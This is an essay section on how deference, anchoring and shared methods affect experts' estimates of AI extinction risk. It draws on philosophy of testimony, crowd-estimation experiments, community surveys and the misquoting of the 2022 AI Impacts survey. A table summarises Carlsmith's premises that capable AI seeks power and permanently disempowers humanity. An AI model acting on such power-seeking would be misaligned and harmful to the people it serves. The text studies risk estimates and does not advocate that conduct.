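The philosopher David Coady objected that choosing whom to follow can take skill. In *When experts disagree* (2006), he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and defends siding with the majority in some cases. Alves and Posselt retell his example of a weather forecast in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute. If many sensible people trust a meteorologist because they know the meteorologist's record, their belief that tomorrow will be cold is some evidence that it will be. They may be bad at meteorology but good at judging meteorologists, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise.

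Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their belief in man-made warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to believe. A layperson could still reasonably side with that majority against a minority who had all examined the evidence themselves.

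Coady's followers can add evidence under Goldman's own ratios if the novice is unsure how reliable the leader is. Suppose the leader is equally likely to be a good judge or a crank. A good judge believes in the danger 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, while a crank believes in it half the time regardless. The leader's word alone then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 2.3. Now suppose each follower assesses only the leader's reliability, and trusts 80% of good judges and 20% of cranks. One follower raises the combined factor to 4.6 and two raise it to 7.1, though neither has examined the danger itself. But no number of followers can raise it above 9, the factor for someone who is definitely a good judge. Endorsements are evidence only of the leader's reliability, so after the first few, further ones add little.

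For extinction estimates, even this limited gain is hard to get. People can check a meteorologist's forecasts within a day, but nobody has a record of correct forecasts of human extinction. Followers have to choose a leader by other signs, such as how good the leader's arguments seem, what the leader has got right about AI progress, or reputation. If they all go by reputation, their choices of whom to trust also depend on one another.

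Jennifer Lackey (2013), in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, went further and rejected the principle that completely dependent opinions add nothing. She distinguishes people who parrot a source from those who rely on it autonomously, by assessing its reliability, watching for evidence against it and comparing its claims with what they already know. Alves and Posselt illustrate this with two food analysts who disagree about whether a pizza contained gluten. A third analyst, who never saw the sample, hears both explanations and accepts the one from the colleague she knows and trusts. She relies entirely on her colleague, but she would have objected if the account had conflicted with what she knows about food testing. Lackey agrees that people who parrot a source add nothing, but thinks this is because they aren't forming beliefs rationally and so aren't the other experts' equals.

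Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, defends a version of the older view. Suppose millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say the chicken is male, the chance that they are right is still 90%, the same as if only one had said so, even if they are all rational and have never met. Barnett concludes that copying is only one way for an opinion to become worthless. Whether a second opinion adds evidence depends on whether someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty.

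This test supports much of Lackey's position. Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from Beth but checks it first, with a 50% chance of correcting a mistake. If Beth is right five times in six and Chad never changes a correct answer, his agreement raises the odds that she is right from 5 to 1 to 10 to 1. If Chad checks the answer but would never change it, his agreement leaves the odds at 5 to 1, however sincere he is.

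Chad might instead check only whether Beth is good at logic. Barnett says this supports her answer, but only through Chad's opinion of Beth. If Chad missed the exam, someone who knew his opinion of her would have just as much reason to trust her answer. This largely settles the dispute for practical purposes. Followers can contribute a judgement about the source or a check of its reasoning. Someone collecting opinions should count that contribution once, and not count the followers' repetition of the source's conclusion.

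### Repeating, agreeing and rebuilding

Suppose a researcher publishes a report with a p(doom) of 10%, the product of three probabilities: a 50% chance that someone builds AI systems more capable than people, a 40% chance that these systems then pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and a 50% chance that this ends in extinction. Three other people later state their own p(doom).

Amir gives 10% because that is the report's figure. On Goldman's account, his estimate adds no evidence beyond the author's opinion. On Coady's account, it depends on why Amir trusts this author. His choice is modest evidence that the author is reliable if he compared several authors and had good grounds for preferring this one, but not if he had heard of no other report.

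Bea read all of the report and agreed with it. Her agreement is stronger evidence the more likely she was to disagree if the report was wrong. Suppose she would accept 90% of sound reports and 60% of unsound ones. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that the report is sound by 1.5, much less than an independent investigation could. Ten readers like her would multiply the odds by about 58, but only if each had a separate chance of spotting the flaw. Readers with the same training tend to miss the same flaws, and when they do, the later readers add little. Their agreement is also weaker evidence if readers who found the report weak said nothing, because those who spoke up would then agree whether or not the report was sound.

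In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén (2020) treats readers like Bea as autonomous because they are influenced by arguments they have assessed themselves, whereas Amir took the author's word. A collector of opinions wants Bea's independent impression, much like the second medical opinion in Dellsén's example, for which a doctor sets aside a colleague's diagnosis.

Carmen keeps the report's three steps but uses her own probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, and gets 3%. Her estimate adds more than Bea's because her inputs reflect her own knowledge and could have been higher or lower than the author's. It would be worth just as much if it had come out at 10%, though her survey answer would then look the same as Amir's.

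Even so, Carmen isn't fully independent of the author. If the report has left out a way people could prevent the disaster, both their figures are too high, and they are too low if it has left out another route to extinction. Like the chicken-sexers, people who use the same method share its faults, even if each applies it perfectly and alone. Likewise, if most superforecasters start from how rarely past technologies have caused disasters on this scale and adjust from there, their estimates will go wrong together if AI differs from those technologies in the ways that matter.

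Dellsén offered a formal proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to the truth. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, showed that the proof depends on an assumption Dellsén hadn't justified. Dellsén assumes that a more autonomous group and a more dependent one are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis if it is true. The dependent group agrees more often overall, so its extra agreement occurs only when the hypothesis is false. If the groups are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the extra agreement occurs when the hypothesis is true, and the dependent group's agreement is the better guide.

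Wright thinks autonomy is also valuable because a hypothesis then has to survive criticism from people with different skills and knowledge. Ten identical experts working alone would be like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. They may do worse than a varied group whose members talk, because one member can use facts the others know but hadn't connected to explain why an alternative fails. On this view, an estimate rebuilt by an economist or a historian would be worth more than one rebuilt by another person with Carmen's background.

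### When influence helps a crowd

If talking can help, we need experiments to find out how influence affects accuracy. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders there in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw no one else's answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's individual answers.

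In the groups that saw other answers, the estimates moved closer together, but their average was no closer to the truth. The range often became so narrow that the truth lay near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident. The private errors had shrunk while the shared error remained, so r had gone up, and the narrow range was not a sign of accuracy. The danger is greatest when a crowd is biased to begin with. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) describes how people then move towards the most common answers and bunch more tightly around the wrong value.

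Individuals may still benefit from seeing what others think. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), people in groups of six judged proportions over three rounds. The median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one interaction and to 9.8 after the next round. This is compatible with the Zurich result, because a person with a wild guess usually improves it by moving towards the group, even if the group's average doesn't change. A researcher may therefore be right to revise an unusual p(doom) after talking to colleagues, even though the revision may not help an outsider who averages everyone's figures.

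Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that a crowd's average can also improve when people see each other's answers. They put 1,360 people into online groups of 40, including comparison groups whose members had no contact with each other. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of contacts, while the centralised networks connected one person to everyone else. Participants made an estimate and revised it twice, and those in networks saw their contacts' average answer before each revision.

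The average became more accurate in the decentralised networks because people with better estimates tended to revise them less. Suppose the true value is 100, two people say 100 and two say 160, so the average is 130. If the accurate pair keep their estimates and the others move halfway to the average, the others end up at 145 and the new average is 122.5. In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the estimate of the person at the centre. This made the average more accurate only if that person's estimate was on the same side of it as the truth.

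Communities that discuss AI risk are probably somewhere between these two types, since a few people have very large audiences but anyone can post a reply. More importantly, the mechanism that helped the decentralised groups may not work for extinction estimates. People who know the answer to an estimation question often realise that they know it, so they have a reason to hold firm. People with firm views about AI extinction have had no feedback on whether they are right, and stubborn people pull a group toward their estimates just as effectively when those estimates are bad.

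The result most favorable to discussion comes from Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*. They asked 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered alone, then talked in groups of five and agreed on joint answers to some of the questions. The average of four groups' answers, which came from 20 people, was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 initial answers.

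The formula for the effective number helps explain how that is possible. Thousands of people who have never spoken can still share an error, and adding more of them doesn't remove it. A conversation can remove it if somebody mentions a useful comparison or spots a mistake in the reasoning. The groups of five also worked separately, so one group's mistake didn't spread to the others. Concerned experts who argue in a single large network lack this protection, and so do superforecasters who discuss their forecasts in a common forum. Errors about AI extinction are also harder to correct through conversation. A person can check a claim about the Eiffel Tower against buildings she knows, but it is much harder to tell whether an argument about AI extinction has corrected an error or introduced one.

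The conflicting results also depend on people's initial estimates. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the initial estimates are spread, so the shape alone doesn't determine whether influence helps.

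This matters for p(doom) because estimates differ by several powers of ten, and a few high ones can dominate an average. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the average is 5.9%. If the right figure is 1%, a group that adopted the estimate of one member chosen at random would get closer than its average nine times out of ten. But if the right figure is 6%, the average is almost exactly right, and adopting any one member's estimate would make the group less accurate.

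## Deference to a few named people

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. These are forecasts of when AI will reach some very advanced level, such as AGI.

### Whom forum users named

Respondents named their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as any of the other answers. Cotra then worked at Open Philanthropy, where she had written a long report that forecast advanced AI by comparing the computing power needed to train it with what brains and evolution have used. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Respondents therefore named Cotra at least about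 four times as often as anyone outside these five people.

Clarke and McCaffary also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little, but the same people still ranked highest.

Some of these people think alike, so the researchers also grouped them by the assumptions and arguments they share. Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano formed one cluster, named after Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formed another, and Kokotajlo was the only member of a third. On this grouping, a respondent who listed Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had consulted closer to one source than three. Clarke and McCaffary say other groupings would also be reasonable.

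Respondents gave more weight to individuals they knew of than to pooled forecasts. Clarke had expected them to rely more on the forecasting site Metaculus and on large surveys of AI researchers. Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, weighted the available forecasts differently, relying less on Cotra and more on Metaculus and a team of forecasters called Samotsvety.

The survey is still weak evidence about extinction estimates. Anyone who saw the announcement could answer, and people interested in deference were probably more likely to. The question was about timelines, and someone can adopt Cotra's date without adopting her view of the danger. A ranking also doesn't show how much people changed their forecasts. Someone who shifted a forecast by one year after reading Cotra and someone who adopted her date would both have ranked her first.

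The large number of respondents who named themselves is also hard to interpret. Respondents had to decide how much checking makes a borrowed view their own, and having no view of one's own is embarrassing in this community. One commenter suggested that the results show whom people *claim* to defer to. Another forum user later admitted that they had perhaps been too eager to report an independent view. They said they had actually been confused, had distrusted other people's methods, and had absorbed beliefs from the people around them. They had also unintentionally given a good deal of weight to Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

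### Chains of deference

Clarke suspected that some of the less prominent people whom respondents named were themselves deferring to the prominent ones. Suppose Lena's own guess for the arrival of AGI is 2060, but she gives half the weight to what her friend Omar says. Omar's own guess is also 2060, but he gives 60% of the weight to Cotra's estimate of 2040. Omar therefore says 2048, and Lena says 2054.

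In the survey, Lena names herself and Omar. She does not name Cotra, although Cotra's opinion makes up 30% of her forecast (0.5 × 0.6). If Cotra moved her date by ten years, Lena's would move by three. Omar would not appear in the main chart if nobody else had named him, because it includes only people with at least two mentions. The published answers are anonymous, so nobody can trace such chains of deference by looking up whom Cotra or Karnofsky named.

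A forum user traced one chain of deference by hand. In 2018, more than a dozen people told this user that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When the user asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. The user then asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The milestone arrived about a year later, so everyone in the chain was right, but their opinions were mostly based on that of one well-placed person.

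The story appears in the comments on a post Clarke wrote to announce the survey. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quote timelines have worked them out themselves, and that the community's knowledge might all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If so, people hear the same views repeatedly and conclude that the question is nearly settled. Groups of friends may also converge on a date for no good reason.

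Clarke proposed that people say where their number comes from. Instead of just saying "median 2040", someone might say that they thought for half an hour, put their own figures into Cotra's model and got 2030, or that they trust Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. Clarke thought conversations about p(doom) could benefit from the same habit.

This only works if people know when they are deferring. One commenter argued that they often don't. A listener hears technical reasons why AI is some number of years away and believes they were persuaded by those reasons, when they were really persuaded by the speaker's reputation. Clarke agreed that this happens and admitted doing it, but didn't consider it deference to examine someone else's argument and find it convincing.

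Another commenter pointed out that people can also be swayed by someone they distrust. If a critic such as the psychologist Gary Marcus says that current methods can't produce AGI, people in AI safety might become *more* confident that it is coming soon. The survey wouldn't detect this, because it gives respondents no way to name people whose opinions they treat as evidence for the opposite view.

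### The argument over Yudkowsky

The fullest public dispute about deference in this community concerns Yudkowsky. In April 2022 he published an essay on LessWrong suggesting that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". Two months later, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's risk estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

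Garfinkel's case rested on Yudkowsky's old forecasts. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably by 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement building an AI that would rewrite its own code and quickly transform the world without much computing power. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's arguments of the early 2010s had too many gaps to support the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers giving at the time.

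Garfinkel admitted that he had deliberately picked bad forecasts and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also stressed that Yudkowsky had explained his reasoning at length and had often warned against too much deference. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was in the low to mid single digits of per cent.

Several people objected to using the earliest examples, since Yudkowsky had publicly disowned everything he wrote before 2002. They compared citing this work to digging up a school essay. Garfinkel answered that few students decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then help found an organisation to prevent it. He found the old prediction relevant because it so closely resembled the current one. He conceded that he hadn't shown how to weigh these failures against Yudkowsky's long experience, and said he should either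 have defended his conclusion better or dropped it.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought the whole approach was wrong. He argued that people who open up a new subject make big claims and get some of them wrong, so their records can look worse than those of people who never made any. In his view, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and Yudkowsky had been right early on that AI risk did. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker isn't necessarily a reliable source of probabilities. He said the first person to take a theory seriously may be a poor judge of how likely it is to be true, because they may be attached to it or may have believed it before the evidence justified it.

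Garfinkel's distinction seems right for p(doom). Ngo's point gives people a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but it doesn't help them choose between 5% and 95%. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who joined the discussion, showed how much can depend on that choice. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone saves humanity only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. A p(doom) of 50% therefore halves the value of preventing the pandemic, while a p(doom) of 99.99% divides it by 10,000.

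But Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and people in the discussion disagreed about what Yudkowsky's number was. Ngo guessed about 95%, because he thought the more extreme figures left out what Yudkowsky calls miracles, cases in which Yudkowsky's claims turn out to be too pessimistic. Someone else thought an anonymous survey answer of 96–98% must be Yudkowsky's. So anyone who deferred to his exact estimate would have been relying partly on rumour.

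Ngo also argued that some people publish their independent impressions, while others publish all-things-considered views, which are usually less extreme and so look better calibrated. If readers trust the more moderate estimates more, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others. The people who did the original thinking then lose influence, and the estimates in circulation contain less and less new judgement.

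It is still unclear how many people took their p(doom) from Yudkowsky. Garfinkel's main evidence was that Yudkowsky's essay about dying with dignity caused a great stir although it contained no substantial new arguments. He couldn't imagine the same essay having nearly as much effect under another name. That suggests that Yudkowsky's opinion mattered in itself, but a stir in the comments doesn't show that people changed their estimates. Some people have also admitted deferring to him. One wrote under Clarke's post that Yudkowsky's account of dangerous AI had seemed sensible in 2014 and 2015, but that they had believed it mainly because Yudkowsky seemed so much smarter.

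### How Hinton lowered a figure

Deference can also lower estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in a 2024 interview that he put the existential threat at more than 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He considered 10 to 20% a plausible figure after taking account of "the opinions of everybody I know".

Hinton unusually clearly stated both an independent impression and an all-things-considered view. The adjustment between them was large. If he had started from exactly 50% and taken a plain weighted average, he would have needed to give other people at least 70% of the weight to get down to 15%, even if they all put the risk at zero. If they put it at 5% on average, they would have needed 78% of the weight.

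Sources have since quoted the two figures separately. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10–20% as Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the figure above 50%. The higher figure is the right one for a reader collecting independent impressions.

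The same page corrects Hinton's statement earlier in the interview that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of doom. People who adjust towards others' opinions can be mistaken about what those opinions are, as Hinton was here.

Hinton's example shows that the effect of deference depends on whom a person listens to. It can't show that deference lowers estimates on average, because he is one person and built his reputation in academic research, outside the forums Clarke surveyed.

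### How far apart the estimates are

If most concerned experts had copied a few leaders, we would expect their estimates to bunch together. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, MIRI and two university institutes, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. He published the 44 replies as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). One question was how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. This is broader than extinction, but close to what people usually mean by p(doom).

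The median answer was 30%, and answers ranged from about 2% to well over 90%. The other question was about the harm from doing too little technical safety research. Of the 43 people who gave a single number for each question, 34 gave a pair that nobody else gave. That is good evidence against plain copying, although people who had moved only part of the way towards someone else's view would also have given different numbers.

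The answers did differ by employer:

| Employer stated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All stated employers except MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| None stated | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 40% | 30% |

Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI. Without them, the mean would be about 35%. A smaller cluster worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where at least four people answered 10%, or very close to it, on both questions. Their colleague Toby Ord had published the same figure a year earlier, but people also tend to answer 10% when they are unsure.

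MIRI's high numbers could reflect deference to Yudkowsky, its co-founder, but they could also come from selection or shared arguments, and we can't tell which from five anonymous answers. Bensinger also warned that some respondents might have given higher answers because they knew the person asking worked at MIRI and was very worried.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) found lower estimates in an earlier survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and got 75 replies. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, which explains part of the difference from Bensinger's survey. But even without MIRI staff, Bensinger's respondents who named an employer had a median of 26%. The surveys also differed in their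 question wording and answer options.

The researchers in the earlier survey also disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen. Supposing that AI had caused one, they gave probabilities for five well-known scenarios, such as a single very powerful system taking control. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario, and 20% for anything else. Clarke and colleagues note that individual answers differed greatly despite these similar medians, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less. People who had adopted a leader's whole view of the future would presumably agree more than this about how the catastrophe would happen. The researchers could still have taken a rough overall probability from a leader and chosen the scenarios themselves.

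The disagreement has continued. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a conference for leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half were between 14% and 50%.

So the community doesn't all repeat a single estimate. But a wide spread doesn't rule out heavy deference, because the people at the top of Clarke and McCaffary's list disagree with one another. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the first powerful AI at 20%, while Kokotajlo put AI doom at 70%. If ten people copied Christiano, ten copied Kokotajlo and ten copied Yudkowsky, their thirty answers would range from 20% to above 90% but reflect only three judgements. The variety of exact answers in Bensinger's survey makes this extreme version unlikely. A milder version, in which people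 start from a leader's view and adjust it, fits the surveys well.

People in the community also seem to overestimate how worried their peers are. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a similar kind of failure. In his 2021 survey, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did so, though opinions may have shifted in between. A forum user later guessed that 35% of people working full-time on AI alignment had a p(doom) above 80%, but only three of the 27 technical researchers in Bensinger's survey had given an answer that high to either question. Strong proponents of AI risk in the XPT also overestimated how worried the other participants were. Someone who defers to what they think the field believes could therefore end up with an estimate above the field's average, without copying anyone in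 particular.

### Whom forecasters follow now

Nobody appears to have repeated the deference survey, but the leading forecasters' own accounts suggest that timelines now depend more on shared measurements from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This length, called the AI's time horizon, has grown quickly.

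Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that her January 2026 forecasts of AI software skills already looked much too conservative a month later. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might overtake humans. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the group calls METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for when AI will automate coding. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also cites METR's doubling times in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, alongside demonstrations of what the latest models could do. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 in *My AI Opinions* and cites the METR graph as one reason.

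Critics can examine METR's tasks and scoring, but a flaw in them would push all these forecasts in the same direction. The AI Futures Project acknowledges serious weaknesses. Its original model used time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. The group says in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what time horizon would match that point, or whether any finite one would.

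Deference to individuals hasn't disappeared either. The date in *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published it, he had moved to 2028, while another author, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2031. One co-author has explained that they gave Kokotajlo the final say because they preferred that to writing by committee. A reader who takes 2027 as the joint estimate of several experts therefore counts one person's outdated forecast several times.

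Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and similar engineers at Redwood and METR, because they know the arguments as well as she does and have more practical experience with the newest systems. Anyone who still follows Cotra on timelines is therefore partly following them. One forecaster, who gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, tries to avoid such deference cascades by usually stating a figure close to their own view. Their median would be somewhat later if they took other people's opinions into account. But they find it hard to separate the two views completely, because even their independent view formed through conversations with many other people.

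## Published figures as anchors

A published p(doom) can influence even people who don't find its author especially trustworthy. Psychologists call a figure an anchor if seeing it pulls later estimates towards it. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

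A figure in a careful report may be worth learning from, but even careful measurement doesn't protect people from anchors. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, 1986) compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, much more precise ones. The old values were off by more than the physicists' stated uncertainties, and measurements from the same period tended to cluster around the then-accepted value. In 1941 a review by the physicist Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 ± 4 km/s, and several experiments from the 1930s agreed. Around 1950, new methods gave results about 16 km/s higher, close to today's value.

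Published figures can influence estimates without anyone copying them. A physicist whose result is far from the accepted value looks for a fault in the equipment and often finds one to correct, but has little reason to keep looking once the result agrees. People who estimate AI risk can do the same. If someone's first estimate is 40% and the published figures are around 5%, she will probably recheck her assumptions, which she might not do if her estimate were 4%. Physicists eventually discovered their error with better instruments, but there is no comparable check on extinction estimates.

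### Ord's 1 in 10 and Carlsmith's 5%

Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century is a judgement, not the output of a model. In *The Precipice* he started from what he took to be the general view of AI experts, that AI has about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He then argued that we shouldn't be shocked if such systems ended up in control of the future. He warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range for AI of about 3% to 30% that the short form "1 in 10" omits.

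In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, broke the argument for this risk into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | What it claims | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build, and afford, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
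| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
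| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith did not regard the resulting 5% as precise, and he thought reasonable answers could range from 0.1% to 40%. As Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), the 5% is also a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith would have added a couple of percentage points for that. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum. The original figure stayed in use, and Carlsmith himself compared other people's estimates with it in 2023.

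Carlsmith knew the earlier estimates when he published his own. In a discussion of his draft, he named three that stood out to him: Ord's 10%, and medians of 5% from two surveys, one by the Future of Humanity Institute in 2008 and one of AI researchers published in 2017. He had also consulted several specialists. His six probabilities show how he got to 5%, and knowing the earlier figures doesn't mean he copied them. But a reader who treats his 5% and those figures as separate findings will probably count some of the same opinion twice.

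In a comment on Carlsmith's draft, Rob Bensinger complained that members of the effective altruism community tended to understate their worries in public, and he thought the figures they published were lowering readers' own estimates. In 2016, for example, Holden Karnofsky had written that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, without saying how much higher the chance might be. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%. Bensinger argued that a cautious lower bound may be enough to justify working on the problem, but that readers then anchor on it. Carlsmith agreed that estimates could be too low for social reasons, but added that people could also exaggerate to be on the safe side. He said he had tried to do neither.

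### How "half of AI researchers" spread

In early 2023 many people heard that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran between June and August 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It got 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

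Three questions were about extinction or a similar outcome. In one, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other two questions were new, and AI Impacts put each to a random subset of respondents.

| Probability respondents gave | Number of answers | Median |
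|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of such machines is extremely bad | 559 | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes the same | 162 | 10% |

The famous claim rests on the third question, where 81 of 162 respondents gave 10% or more. Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two, yet its median estimate was twice as high. AI Impacts says the difference may be due to chance, because different people answered the two questions. It also says a more specific story may sound more plausible even though it is less probable.

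Chance could easily have this effect because people like round numbers. On the question with 559 answers, the median was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave 10% or more, so hardly anyone can have answered between those two figures. If a few more people in every hundred had said 10%, the median would have doubled. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, notes in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that another 25% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

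The claim then changed as people repeated it. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, used it in a popular talk. Harris said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". He kept the part about control, but he attributed the view of the 162 people who answered to AI researchers in general and left out the alternative of disempowerment. Someone who thinks that humans will survive but permanently lose power could have answered 10% to the survey without expecting anyone to go extinct. BroBible quoted Harris under the headline *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, which also leaves out the 10%.

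The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in Futurism, wrote that half the researchers in the field put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 10% or more. He left out the survey question's references to disempowerment and loss of control. When the survey asked about AI in general, the median answer was 5%.

Harris and Raskin also wrote an essay for the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. As quoted in Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023), they kept the words about disempowerment but attributed the answer to half of more than 700 academics and researchers. Roughly that many people took the survey, but fewer than a quarter of them answered the question. They compared the situation to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it see a 10% chance of a crash.

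The journalist Mathias Sundin objected to this reading of the survey in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023). He pointed out that nobody knows how to build the kind of AI in question, and compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. He also noted that 20% of the 559 respondents to one question gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, compared with only 9% for an extremely bad outcome.

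Sundin's main criticism, that the question had a response rate of 4%, is mistaken. He divided the 162 people who answered it by the 4,271 AI Impacts had contacted, but most of those who took the survey never saw the question. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group assigns questions at random so that it can ask more of them, and that few people skip a question they see. The relevant response rate is therefore 17%. With 162 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error on "half" is about plus or minus eight percentage points. That margin doesn't account for any difference between the people who replied to the survey and the 83% who didn't.

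So it is fair to say that about half of the researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. The 48% on the larger question also supports this. The retellings were mostly wrong about who had answered and what they were asked. People can misread the lower figure in a different way. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace warns that a median of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

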